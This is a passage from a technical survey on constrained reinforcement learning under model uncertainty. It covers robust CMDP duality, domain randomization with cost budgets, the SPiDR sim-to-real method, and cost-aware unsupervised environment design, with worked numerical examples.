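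where L(π, λ) is the reward minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds d. The left side is the best reward of any feasible policy.

In an ordinary CMDP, the proof combines reward and cost into r − λc and sums it over the policy's occupancy measure. This total is linear in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped. With uncertain dynamics, the reward and cost use occupancy measures under different worst-case kernels. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) explain that L is then no longer a linear function of one occupancy measure, so the proof fails.

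Ma and colleagues show that the conclusion can fail too. In the aisle, a policy with worst-case cost k has a worst-case reward of k/(3 − k), which curves upward as k increases. For the budget of 17/9, the best policy tries to leave 47% of the time and earns 1.70. No multiplier selects it:

| Chance of trying to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | When this policy maximizes L |
|---|---|---|---|
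| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | λ at most 2.45 |
| 47% | 1.70 | 1.89 | never |
| 100% | 1.45 | 1.78 | λ at least 2.45 |

An algorithm that finds the best policy for each λ therefore alternates between exceeding the budget and staying below it. The right side of the duality equation is 1.73, so the gap is about 0.03. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but for a threshold equivalent to a budget of 1, which no policy can meet. Their theorem still holds because the gap is positive at budgets that policies can meet.

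This is compatible with the strong duality that Zhang and colleagues proved, because the two results concern different kinds of policy. Ma and colleagues consider stationary policies, which may randomize at each step but always use the same probabilities in the same state. Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on drawing a policy at random before each episode. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between never trying to leave and always trying, its worst-case cost is exactly 17/9 and its worst-case reward is 1.73, so the gap disappears.

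The visit-weighted average that reproduces such a coin toss in a single policy depends on the kernel, so with uncertain dynamics no stationary policy has to match the coin toss under all kernels at once. (*Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses "strong duality" for a different exchange, between the choice of policy and the choice of kernel, which rectangular sets do permit.)

With strong duality, we still have to find the best policy for a given λ. Standard methods improve a policy by using current estimates of future value to choose the best action in each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that no update of this kind works for robust CMDPs in general. They solve a special case in which, at each step, the adversary may move the agent to any state with probability β. They assume an inescapable fail state that is the worst outcome for both the reward and the constraint. The same transition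 kernel is then worst for both, and the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP with a discount factor of γ(1 − β).

Their constraints are lower limits on utilities that stay at zero after a failure. An engineer who uses costs instead has to assign the maximum cost to every step after a crash. If a crash ended the episode with no further cost, lowering the discount factor would make later costs count less and could produce a more dangerous policy.

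In their 2024 car-racing experiment, Zhang and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to β values of about 2.6% and 5.3%. The resulting policies kept to limits on slow driving and driving at the track's edge under more changes in engine power, inertia, braking and steering than the policy trained at 0.95 did.

### Methods without a multiplier

Other methods avoid strong duality by working with the constraint directly. Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Sun, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, updates the policy in two steps:

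1. Estimate the kernel that is worst for reward, and improve the policy under it without changing the policy by more than a limit δ, measured by KL divergence.
2. Estimate the kernel that is worst for the constraint, and move to the closest policy that satisfies a local approximation of the constraint.

Because the second step works even from an infeasible policy, training can recover after exceeding the budget. Sun and colleagues bound how far one update from a feasible policy can exceed the budget, but the bound is very loose. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, it is at least 6 million × √(δ/2). Keeping it below 1 would require δ under 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would almost stop training. In their experiments, RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training on three small problems, while a similar method that ignored uncertainty violated it on two of them. RCPO also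 earned more reward than two such methods on a noisy robot task.

Ma and colleagues' Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) optimizes one goal at a time. If a worst-case cost is over budget by more than a tolerance, the next update reduces that cost. If the reward has fallen too far below a recorded target, the next update raises the reward. When a policy passes both tests, the algorithm records a new target, and it eventually returns the best such policy it has found.

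After T updates, the policy's reward differs from the best feasible reward by at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√T and the other to c, the diameter of the kernel set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between two allowed distributions for the same state and action. The bound on how far the policy can exceed the budget has the same two terms. More training shrinks only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest for wide sets, which protect against the most changes in dynamics. Ma and colleagues added the second term after a discussion on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, exposed an error in the proof. They acknowledge that training on the nominal kernel alone should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem does not establish that robust training does better.

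The proof also requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum probability under its worst kernel. Ma and colleagues suggest ensuring this by drawing each episode's initial state uniformly from all states. But if training enforces the budget over those episodes, it limits expected cost under uniform starts rather than under the starts expected in deployment.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In a grid world, they trained on a floor without slipping and tested on a slippery one. RRPO took a longer, safer path to the target, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it builds on, took the shortest path past the hazards. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, they raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO incurred much less cost for speeding than CRPO. These two comparisons test the value of allowing for uncertainty. In a third, on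 a simulated running robot, RRPO earned more reward within the energy limit than a robust method that, unlike RRPO, uses a multiplier.

### Remembering how much of the budget is left

A stationary policy can lose reward under uncertainty because it ignores the cost already incurred in the episode. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example, restated here with costs. An episode first takes one of two branches. Reward and cost are both 1 in the first branch and both 0 in the second. The branches then meet, and the agent either goes fast, with a reward and cost of 1 each, or goes slowly, with a reward and cost of 0. The cost budget is 1, and the probability of the first branch is between 0.4 and 0.6.

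An agent that remembers its branch can go slowly after the first branch and fast after the second. Every episode then has a reward and a cost of exactly 1 under any kernel. An agent without memory goes fast with the same probability f after either branch. Its worst-case cost is 0.6 + f, so f can be at most 0.4, and its worst-case reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the probability of the first branch were known to be 0.5, this agent could set f to 0.5 and earn 1 on average, so memory would not help.

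Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state, as *Saute RL* does for its almost-sure constraint. Their algorithm samples every state and action in a simulator to estimate the nominal kernel, then works backwards from the last step. At each combination of state and remaining budget, a small linear program maximizes the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case future cost within what is left. For total variation and chi-square sets, they state that a number of samples proportional to

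SAH⁵ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to bring both the lost reward and the excess cost below ε. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10¹¹, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For KL sets, the bound also contains 1/ζ², where ζ is the smallest positive transition probability, so a transition that occurs once in a thousand times contributes a factor of a million.

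The claim about reward cannot hold in general for an average budget. The algorithm requires the remaining budget to hold at every state, so one branch cannot use budget left over from another. With starts A and B, and a first transition that leads to B 20% of the time, the algorithm would go fast from B at most 30% of the time and earn 0.86, even when the kernel is known exactly. The best policy for the average budget earns 0.90. The algorithm also maximizes reward alone in any state that cannot meet its remaining budget, such as a blocked aisle, and the resulting costs still count towards the average. It better suits an engineer who wants the remaining budget to hold throughout an episode.

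Ganguly and Ghosh compared their algorithm with RNPG (another policy-gradient method for robust CMDPs) and a robust version of CRPO. On a six-state river-crossing problem, all three reached the same worst-case reward, but the new algorithm got there in fewer iterations and stayed feasible. On randomly generated problems, it mostly met the constraint while the other two did not. Both tests are small. Also, an iteration of a method that plans backwards may take more or less computation than a policy-gradient update.

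Robust training is even harder with several budgets. With one budget and a rectangular set, an engineer can check whether any policy is feasible by minimizing the worst-case cost, which the backward calculation does efficiently. With several budgets, each cost may have its own worst kernel, and Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy satisfies every budget is NP-hard. Ganguly and Ghosh's method can handle several budgets by tracking what remains of each, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of budgets. If each remaining budget takes 100 possible values, three budgets multiply the number of states by a million.

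## Using domain randomization with a cost constraint

Robotics teams usually prepare a policy trained in simulation for a real machine with domain randomization, which draws new simulator settings, such as friction, mass and motor strength, for each training episode. Few train against a worst-case transition kernel. Domain randomization needs no adversary, and a simulator can run thousands of settings in parallel on one graphics card. Adding a cost constraint takes one extra line in the training objective, but the constraint protects the real robot less than it seems to.

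### Averaging the cost over simulator settings

Let μ be the distribution of simulator settings ξ. For a given policy, let J(ξ) be the expected reward under setting ξ and g(ξ) the expected cost. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the natural extension of domain randomization to a cost budget as

maximize E_μ[J(ξ)] subject to E_μ[g(ξ)] ≤ d.

This is the familiar constraint with μ as the training distribution, so ordinary Lagrangian training can handle it. But a deployed robot has one mass and one set of motors, which are not redrawn from μ for every episode. The distribution μ represents the designer's uncertainty about them. The robot meets its budget only if g(ξ) ≤ d at its own setting.

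Suppose a policy has a budget of 25, and its expected costs under five equally likely friction settings are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45. The average is 24, so the policy is feasible, but a robot on a floor with either of the last two settings has an expected cost over budget for as long as it works there. A policy can be feasible even when almost every setting is over budget. If one of 20 equally likely settings has an expected cost of 0 and the other 19 have 26 each, the average is 24.7.

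A designer can instead require g(ξ) ≤ d for every setting, which includes the real robot's setting if it is in the range. The policy above violates this constraint because its g(ξ) reaches 45. As with a budget for every scenario, one extreme setting can dominate training.

One compromise is to constrain the mean cost over the worst fraction of settings. If the mean over the worst fifth is at most d, fewer than a fifth of settings can be over budget. A designer whose beliefs about the real robot match μ can then put the chance that it exceeds its budget below 20%.

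All three constraints take g(ξ) from the simulators, so none of them corrects an error that every simulator shares. In a race-car task, As and colleagues trained on a simplified steering model that leaves out tyre-ground interaction, then tested on a model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. The policy trained with domain randomization exceeded the budget, and still did after they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, presumably because no throttle setting makes up for the missing tyre forces.

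### A counterexample with nearly perfect simulators

As and colleagues also construct a small problem in which domain randomization fails although every simulator is within any chosen distance ε of reality. The agent chooses once between two actions, here called fast and slow, and then moves permanently to one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, slow leads to the costly state with probability 1/2 and fast with probability 1/2 + ε. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The cost budget is (1/2 + ε)γ/(1 − γ).

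With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 50.49, and the two choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Chance of costly state, simulated | Chance of costly state, real | Cost, simulated | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 51% | 52% | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Slow | 50% | 51% | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The fast policy earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation, so training selects it, but its real cost is over budget. All the simulators are identical, so training would still select it if the constraint applied to every setting or to the worst fraction of settings.

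The excess equals εγ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as the simulators improve, so this is another case of a policy that uses its whole budget and has no room for error. An error of one percentage point in the probability of a single transition adds almost a full unit of cost, because the agent never leaves the costly state. Training with a budget of 49.5 would have led to the safe choice, but an engineer would have to know ε to set that budget.

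### How SPiDR changes the cost

SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") is based on an upper bound on the real cost. For a state s and action a, let D(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the policy's real expected future cost as a function of the state.

Imagine running the policy in the simulator for t steps and then continuing in the real world from the state it has reached. Switching one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected future cost by at most L × D(s, a), discounted by γᵗ⁺¹. Adding up these changes over all steps gives

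real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL E[Σ γᵗ D(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the expectation is over simulated episodes. Averaging over μ gives the same bound for a randomized simulator. If the designer knew D and L, they could therefore train on the altered cost

c(s, a) + γL max D(s, a),

with the maximum over all simulator settings. Any policy that keeps this altered cost within d in simulation also keeps the real cost within d. (The formula in the paper divides the penalty by a further 1 − γ. That suits a bound written with normalized visit frequencies, but in a discounted sum it makes the penalty 100 times larger than necessary when γ = 0.99.)

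In the counterexample, L is 100 and the penalty on the first step is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99. Slow then has an altered cost of exactly 50.49 and fast has 51.48, so training selects slow.

Without real data, nobody knows D or L. SPiDR replaces the penalty with a measure of how much the simulators disagree:

1. Draw a batch of settings from μ and run the policy in each one. Give each run an ensemble of n further settings, also drawn from μ.
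2. At every step, simulate the next state from the current state and action in all n members of the ensemble. Compute v(s, a), the variance of these next states, summed over the components of the state.
3. Record the cost as c + λv, where λ is now a fixed weight and not the Lagrange multiplier. Continue the episode with the run's own setting.
4. Train on the recorded episodes with any CMDP algorithm and the original budget d.

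SPiDR changes only the recorded cost, so As and colleagues could combine it with three different ways of enforcing the constraint. They tested different ensemble sizes on three tasks, and ensembles of eight or more members kept the policy within budget on all of them. Using up to 32 members added little training time.

They use only simulation to choose λ, making the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test policies on the real system, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the initial λ was large enough. Because they use these trials to help select the policy, they cannot also use them to certify it.

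Lowering the training budget is simpler, but As and colleagues found that budgets of 7.5 and 0 both failed on their real race car. A lower budget doesn't push the policy toward states where the simulator is accurate. Training algorithms also work poorly with a budget of zero. The algorithm here never found a policy that met it, so the failure at zero comes partly from training.

### Results in simulation and on two robots

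As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks: a navigation task, the race car, and four tasks in which a cart with a pole, a walker, a quadruped or a humanoid must move within limits on its joints or position. In most of them, the test simulator varied properties that training had held fixed. On the navigation task, for example, joint damping fell by up to 40% and mass rose by up to 5%. SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks. Neither training with a single setting nor ordinary domain randomization met it on any of them. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did about as well as SPiDR on the four movement tasks, but only SPiDR met the budget with the race car.

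The real robots were a remote-controlled race car, tested five times per policy, and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, tested ten times per policy. The car's cost depended on its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, with an extra 1 for each step outside the arena. The quadruped's cost was 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. On both robots, domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings.

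Caution did not reduce reward much in these trials. The car reached its goal more reliably with SPiDR, because the policy from ordinary randomization drove too fast and overshot. On the quadruped, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The likely reason, according to As and colleagues, is that it was trained without any randomization.

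An outside comparison is less favorable. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained several methods in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 new ones with shifted parameters. The budget was 10 for navigation and 20 for driving.

| Task | Method | Training cost | Test cost | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
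| Navigation | Single setting | 9.70 | 29.62 | 91.43 |
| Navigation | Domain randomization | 9.63 | 35.92 | 83.17 |
| Navigation | SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 43.44 |
| Driving | Single setting | 19.27 | 30.98 | 284.44 |
| Driving | Domain randomization | 15.38 | 21.58 | 405.28 |
| Driving | SPiDR | 15.55 | 18.53 | 279.88 |

On navigation, every method met the budget in training, but domain randomization's cost afterward was 3.6 times the budget, higher than the cost after training with a single setting. SPiDR removed most of the excess but still ended 12% over budget, with about half the reward. Its agent sometimes stopped moving, which avoids cost but earns no reward. On driving, rewards vary so much between runs that the differences between methods mean little. Han and Feng's own method, which estimates the real setting during deployment, met the budget on both tasks.

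Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, found that SPiDR stayed within budget on three simulated benchmarks, but only with a λ tuned to each deployment environment. These tests are good evidence that the penalty reduces violations, but much weaker evidence that a designer can find the right λ before seeing the real system.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

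The safety theorem for SPiDR assumes a penalty at least as large as the true error term. As and colleagues justify using v instead with a second theorem. With high probability, it bounds the largest distance between any simulator and reality by

C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε now limits two KL divergences: that of the real transitions from the average simulator, and that of each simulator from the same average. A larger ensemble has no effect on the ε term. It stands for the error that remains when all simulators agree with each other and are wrong.

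A large enough λ can still cover that term, because the theorem also assumes that the simulated next states have a minimum spread, which keeps v above zero. But the λ required depends on ε, so choosing it requires knowing how far the simulators are from reality.

Some of the spread also comes from chance rather than error, because SPiDR computes v from randomly sampled next states. In the counterexample, the simulators are identical, yet with a large ensemble v is about 0.2499 for fast and 0.25 for slow. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for slow, the choice that is safe in reality. Only λ = 3.96 gives the right policy. With λ = 2, the trained policy goes fast about half the time, at a real cost of 50.98. With λ = 4, no policy meets the altered budget.

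Penalizing disagreement did work on the race car, even though every training simulator lacked tyre forces, probably because the simulators disagree most where they are all least accurate. On the cart with a pole, As and colleagues found that v generally grew with the force of the action and peaked near the unstable upright position. Penalizing v makes a policy gentler, and gentler driving also reduces the sliding that the simulators left out.

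The penalty would not help with an error that all the simulators share and that matters at low speed. If every simulator places a warehouse shelf 10 centimetres from its true position, they all predict the same smooth motion past it, and the real robot hits the shelf.

### When the starting states also change

SPiDR's analysis assumes the same initial-state distribution ρ in simulation and reality, so it does not cover a change in starting states, and neither does the usual robust CMDP.

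Tangri and Calliess use a bound on the difference between simulated and real expected cost that includes this shift:

c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)).

Here c_max is the largest cost per step, ε₀ is the total variation distance between the two initial-state distributions, and ε_T is the average total variation distance between simulated and real next-state distributions. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, an ε₀ of 0.1 can raise the expected cost by up to 10 even if the dynamics are exact. An ε_T of 0.01 can raise it by up to 99, almost the largest cost possible, so the bound is too loose to set a useful margin for most simulators.

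Randomizing the starting states along with the physics does not remove the problem when the constraint is on the average cost. However, SPiDR's bound holds from each starting state separately, so if the penalty is large enough, the altered cost from each start can replace the worst-case cost G(s) in the earlier constraint over a set of starting distributions.

### Choosing the randomization range

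A randomization range that is too narrow may exclude the real robot, while a wide one makes the policy cautious everywhere. According to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), wide ranges usually produce robust but inefficient policies. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in following forward speed commands was 0.35 metres per second after training with a narrow range, 0.20 with a reference range and 0.27 with a wide one. The reference range was a compromise chosen for that robot, so its lower error is weak evidence of which range suits another.

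With a cost budget, a wide range can also leave no feasible policy. Suppose the lowest achievable expected cost rises steadily from 5 on a floor with friction 0.8 to 45 at friction 0.2, and the budget is 25. If training draws friction uniformly from some minimum up to 0.8, the lowest possible minimum depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Lowest friction the range can include |
|---|---|
| Every setting | 0.50 |
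| Mean of the worst fifth | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.20 |

These are best cases, since they assume one policy achieves the lowest cost on every floor. The average constraint can be met over the widest range only because it allows the policy to exceed the budget on all floors with friction below 0.5.

In SPiDR, a wider range also raises the penalty. If the next state changes in proportion to a uniformly distributed parameter, doubling the parameter's range quadruples its contribution to v. A designer who widens the range for safety may therefore have to lower λ to keep the problem feasible.

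Data from the real system can narrow the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze a method that fits a normal distribution ν of settings to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. It chooses the ν that maximizes

Σ ln E_ν[p_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions from s to s′ under action a. Suppose that some simulator setting matches reality exactly and that the data distinguish it from every other distribution of settings. As the log grows, the fitted distribution then converges to that single setting, with zero spread. This happens because the formula averages over settings separately for each transition. One fixed robot does not change its mass between transitions, so any spread in ν makes the data less likely.

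The spread of ν is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the designer should be. Suppose each recorded transition shows an unknown drift plus normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation σ. The best-fitting variance of ν is the observed variance minus σ², or zero if that is negative. With ten transitions, this variance is zero about 65% of the time, so training would use a single drift value, even though that value typically misses the true drift by about 0.3σ. The theorems concern a log that grows without limit, so they don't establish a safe width for a log of a given size.

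A confidence region works better with a cost budget. For control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proposes drawing settings uniformly from an ellipsoid around the estimate, chosen to contain the true system with high probability. In the drift example, a 95% interval after ten transitions extends 0.62σ on either side of the estimate. If the policy meets its budget at every setting in that interval, and the simulator is otherwise accurate, the designer can be 95% confident that the real robot meets it too. Meeting the budget only on average over the interval would not justify that confidence.

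Recorded data also leave some parameters undetermined. A log of gentle driving contains almost no information about grip in a hard turn, so many grip values fit the log equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate then approaches the set of equally well-fitting distributions, but nothing determines which of them it ends up near. The designer should keep a wide range for such parameters, especially if the new policy will drive harder than the one that produced the log.

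When no simulator setting matches reality, the fit converges to the settings that best explain the data. Fickinger and colleagues bound how much the remaining error can change a policy's expected reward, assuming that every episode begins in the same state. Their proof also applies to costs between 0 and 1 per step. Over H steps, the expected cost changes by at most H²Δ, where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and fitted next-state distributions over all states and actions. For a 1,000-step episode with 5 units of budget to spare, the bound guarantees that the policy stays within budget only if Δ is at most 0.000005. If the simulator and the real machine are both deterministic, even a tiny error in the next state makes Δ equal to 1.

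## Generating adversarial scenarios without enforcing the budget on the wrong mix

Domain randomization draws its settings from a fixed distribution, so a policy keeps training in empty corridors after it has learned to handle them, while crowded ones stay rare. Unsupervised environment design (UED) automatically chooses training scenarios and adjusts them as the policy improves, which can teach it to handle rare, high-cost scenarios in far fewer episodes. But UED also changes the distribution over which training averages the cost, so the Lagrange multiplier may enforce the budget on the mix of scenarios UED generates rather than the intended one.

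### How UED picks scenarios

In UED, a teacher proposes scenarios and a student, the policy in training, learns from them. A teacher that simply minimized the student's reward would soon propose mazes with no route to the goal. Most methods therefore score a scenario by regret:

regret(ξ) = (highest expected reward of any policy in ξ) − (student's expected reward in ξ).

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a maze that the student solves 60% of the time and the best policy always solves has a regret of 0.4. A maze that nobody can solve has a regret of zero. If the teacher maximizes regret, the student minimizes it, and they reach an equilibrium where neither can do better, the student has the lowest possible worst-case regret, called minimax regret.

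The original UED method, PAIRED (2020), estimates regret by training two students on the same scenarios. The teacher's reward is the difference between the students' scores, so the teacher looks for scenarios that one student can solve and the other cannot. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains why this often works poorly. In a maze, the teacher has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any feedback. In a car-racing task, one student fell behind early, and the other kept beating it even on easy tracks. The teacher could therefore earn its reward from increasingly simple tracks, and after 5 million steps the weaker student still could not drive around simple round ones.

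Prioritized level replay draws scenarios at random instead of learning to generate them, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for repeated training. The score is usually an estimate of regret based on how far the student's results exceed its own predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such scores on 2,500 robot-navigation layouts. Both tracked the student's success rate more closely than its room for improvement, so much of the training went to layouts the student had already mastered. Ranking layouts by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, gave better results. This score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for layouts the student always or never solves.

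Guarantees for these methods used to hold only if training reached an equilibrium, which nothing ensured. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replace the generator with a probability y(ξ) for each scenario in a fixed buffer. The teacher maximizes

Σ y(ξ) × score(ξ) + α × entropy(y),

where the entropy term stops it from putting all its weight on one scenario. For given scores, the best y(ξ) is proportional to e^(score/α), the same exponential form as the worst mix in a KL ambiguity set. Monette and colleagues prove that if the score is regret and the teacher learns much faster than the student, training comes close to a point where neither can gain from a small change. Their practical version relaxes some of the proof's assumptions, and it outperformed earlier methods on two of three tasks.

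More recent work makes the search more efficient or broader. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) adds synthetic data to the teacher's training so that the teacher needs fewer trials with the student. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges scenarios in a graph from easy to hard and moves to the next scenario on a path only after the student masters the current one. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates tasks together with the environments in which the student performs them. All of these methods were designed to improve reward.

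### What a cost budget changes

Suppose a designer adds a cost budget by running ordinary Lagrangian training on the generated scenarios. If G is the teacher's distribution, the multiplier λ responds to the average cost under G, so training enforces

E_G[g] ≤ d

instead of the intended E_P[g] ≤ d. The table shows the effect for the delivery robot, with a budget of 1 and a cost of 0.5 on routine trips.

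| Crowded trips in training | Permitted cost per crowded trip | Expected cost when 5% of trips are crowded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 25.5 | 1.75 |

A teacher that makes half the trips crowded produces a policy that uses little more than half its budget in practice, which probably lowers its reward. A teacher that favors low-cost scenarios makes a more dangerous error, because its policy can exceed the budget in practice. This could happen with the car-racing teacher that drifted towards simple tracks, or with the scores that favored mastered layouts, if easy scenarios are also low-cost.

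For a policy that observes the scenario, λ is the main way in which the wrong mix does lasting harm. Given λ, the best behavior in a crowd maximizes reward minus λ times cost in that crowd, however often crowds occur. A teacher can therefore change the frequencies to speed up learning, as long as λ comes from the right distribution. (A small neural network may still handle frequent scenarios better at the expense of rare ones.)

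One way to correct λ is to multiply each generated episode's cost by the importance weight P(ξ)/G(ξ) before averaging. If half the training trips are crowded, each crowded trip has a weight of 0.1 and each routine trip a weight of 1.9. With a cost of 9 for crowded trips and 0.5 for routine ones, the raw average is 4.75, while the weighted average is 0.925, which is the expected cost under P.

Adversarial sampling can make this estimate more precise. The weighted costs hardly vary, at 0.9 for a crowded trip and 0.95 for a routine one. If every trip has the average cost for its kind, 100 generated trips give a standard error of 0.0025, compared with 0.185 for 100 trips drawn from P. The costs of real trips also vary within each kind, so the gain would be smaller. A teacher that makes only 2% of trips crowded raises the standard error to 0.31, because the estimate depends on a few trips with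 large weights.

Computing the weights requires knowing G(ξ), which is difficult when scenarios come from a constantly changing replay buffer. This is easier in Monette and colleagues' framework, where the teacher's probabilities are explicit. Their proof also requires every scenario in the buffer to keep a minimum probability, which prevents extreme weights. But the weights cannot correct for scenarios that never entered the buffer.

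The designer can avoid the need for weights by using a separate sample to estimate the cost. The designer trains the policy on generated scenarios but updates λ using only the costs of extra episodes drawn from P. The robust version of prioritized level replay already runs the policy on new random scenarios to score them, without training on those episodes. If the designer draws these scenarios from P, the same episodes can supply the cost estimate, so no extra ones are needed. To enforce the budget on a known deployment distribution or on the worst-case weights over a fixed scenario list, the designer can draw the episodes from that mix instead of P.

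### Scenarios the policy cannot observe

When the policy cannot observe the scenario, training on the wrong mix also leads it to learn the wrong scenario probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. In their example, a self-driving car drives on roads that are occasionally icy, and the ice is hard to see in advance. A teacher that favors difficult scenarios would present icy roads often, so the car would learn that ice is common and drive slowly even in good weather.

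Suppose 2% of real roads are icy, but the teacher makes it 50%. The car feels a slight slip on 80% of icy roads and 5% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of ice after a slip is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05),

or about 25%. Under the teacher's distribution it is 94%. Even without a slip, the chance of ice is 17% in training but only 0.4% in reality.

Jiang and colleagues show that, without a budget, the shift is harmless if the policy's observations so far reveal the scenario and training includes every scenario that can occur in reality. With a budget, revealing the scenario is not enough. Even if the delivery robot can see a crowd clearly, λ still depends on how often crowds appear in training.

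Jiang and colleagues describe two corrections. The simpler one, naive grounding, lets the teacher control everything except the hidden variables, which come from their true distribution. The car then learns the right beliefs but gets little practice on ice. Their own method, SAMPLR, keeps the extra icy roads and changes what the policy learns from them:

1. Use the true frequency of ice to calculate how likely each possible current state is, given what the car has observed.
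2. Draw a state from these probabilities and simulate the policy's action there.
3. Train on the resulting reward and next state, instead of those from the teacher's road.

After a slip on an icy road, for example, about three quarters of the simulated steps take place on a dry road. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state and a known or estimated distribution for the hidden variables. In two test domains, it learned robust policies where prioritized level replay failed because of the shift.

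SAMPLR alone would not correct a cost budget. A designer could also record costs from the simulated steps, but slips would still be too frequent. The car detects one on 42.5% of training roads, compared with 6.5% of real ones, so averaging the simulated costs would give too much weight to what happens after a slip. Jiang and colleagues don't need to correct for this because they have no budget, so the policy can choose the best action after each history separately. With a budget, λ still needs importance weights or a separate sample. If only λ were corrected, the policy would still be trained as if ice were more likely than it is. Applying the importance weights to both rewards and costs in the policy update corrects that overestimate too, though the estimates may be noisier.

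### Scenarios that no policy can handle

A teacher that maximizes cost is drawn to impossible scenarios. The warehouse robot has a lowest achievable expected cost of 5 from a clear aisle and 45 from a blocked one. If its current policy costs 20 and 46, the teacher keeps choosing blocked aisles, where the policy can improve by only 1. Subtracting the lowest achievable cost m(ξ) gives a better score:

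g(ξ) − m(ξ).

This is 15 for clear aisles and 1 for blocked ones, so the teacher chooses clear aisles.

But a policy may also have costs above the minimum because it is using its budget well. In the earlier problem with starts A and B, the best policy goes fast from B half the time when 20% of episodes begin there. Its cost from B is 2 above the minimum, compared with 1 from A, so the teacher would keep choosing B even though the policy is already optimal. The designer can avoid this by applying regret to the priced objective:

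(highest achievable E[R − λC] in ξ) − (policy's E[R − λC] in ξ).

With the correct multiplier, λ = 0.25, this score is zero for both starts. The score must be recalculated as λ changes, and it requires an estimate of the best policy in each scenario. PAIRED's second student could provide that estimate if it trained on the same penalized objective.

Driving researchers often use simpler tests of whether a collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses the car's motion in the two seconds before impact to check whether a generic controller would have had enough room or time to avoid the collision. It treats the result as only weak evidence that the driving system could have done better. *FREA* (2024) estimates the set of states from which some policy can avoid a collision, then trains the surrounding traffic to create danger without pushing the car outside that set. This produced more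 near misses and fewer unavoidable collisions. However, data from a single driving policy reveals only part of this set (*SaFeR*, 2026), so a filter based on such data may reject scenarios that a better driver could survive.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) trains its generator to prefer scenarios that a rule-based expert can complete safely. Out of roughly 15,000 generated scenarios, the number the expert could not handle fell from 606 to 20. The scenarios stayed dangerous, with minimum time to collision still averaging about 0.58 seconds. But the expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so some of these scenarios may still be impossible for a car that relies on its sensors.

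Leaving impossible scenarios out of policy training saves effort, but the designer should keep them in the sample that updates λ if they occur in deployment. Otherwise, λ would settle at a value that lets the policy use the whole budget in clear aisles, and the blocked aisles would push the average cost over the budget.

### Safe Curriculum Generation

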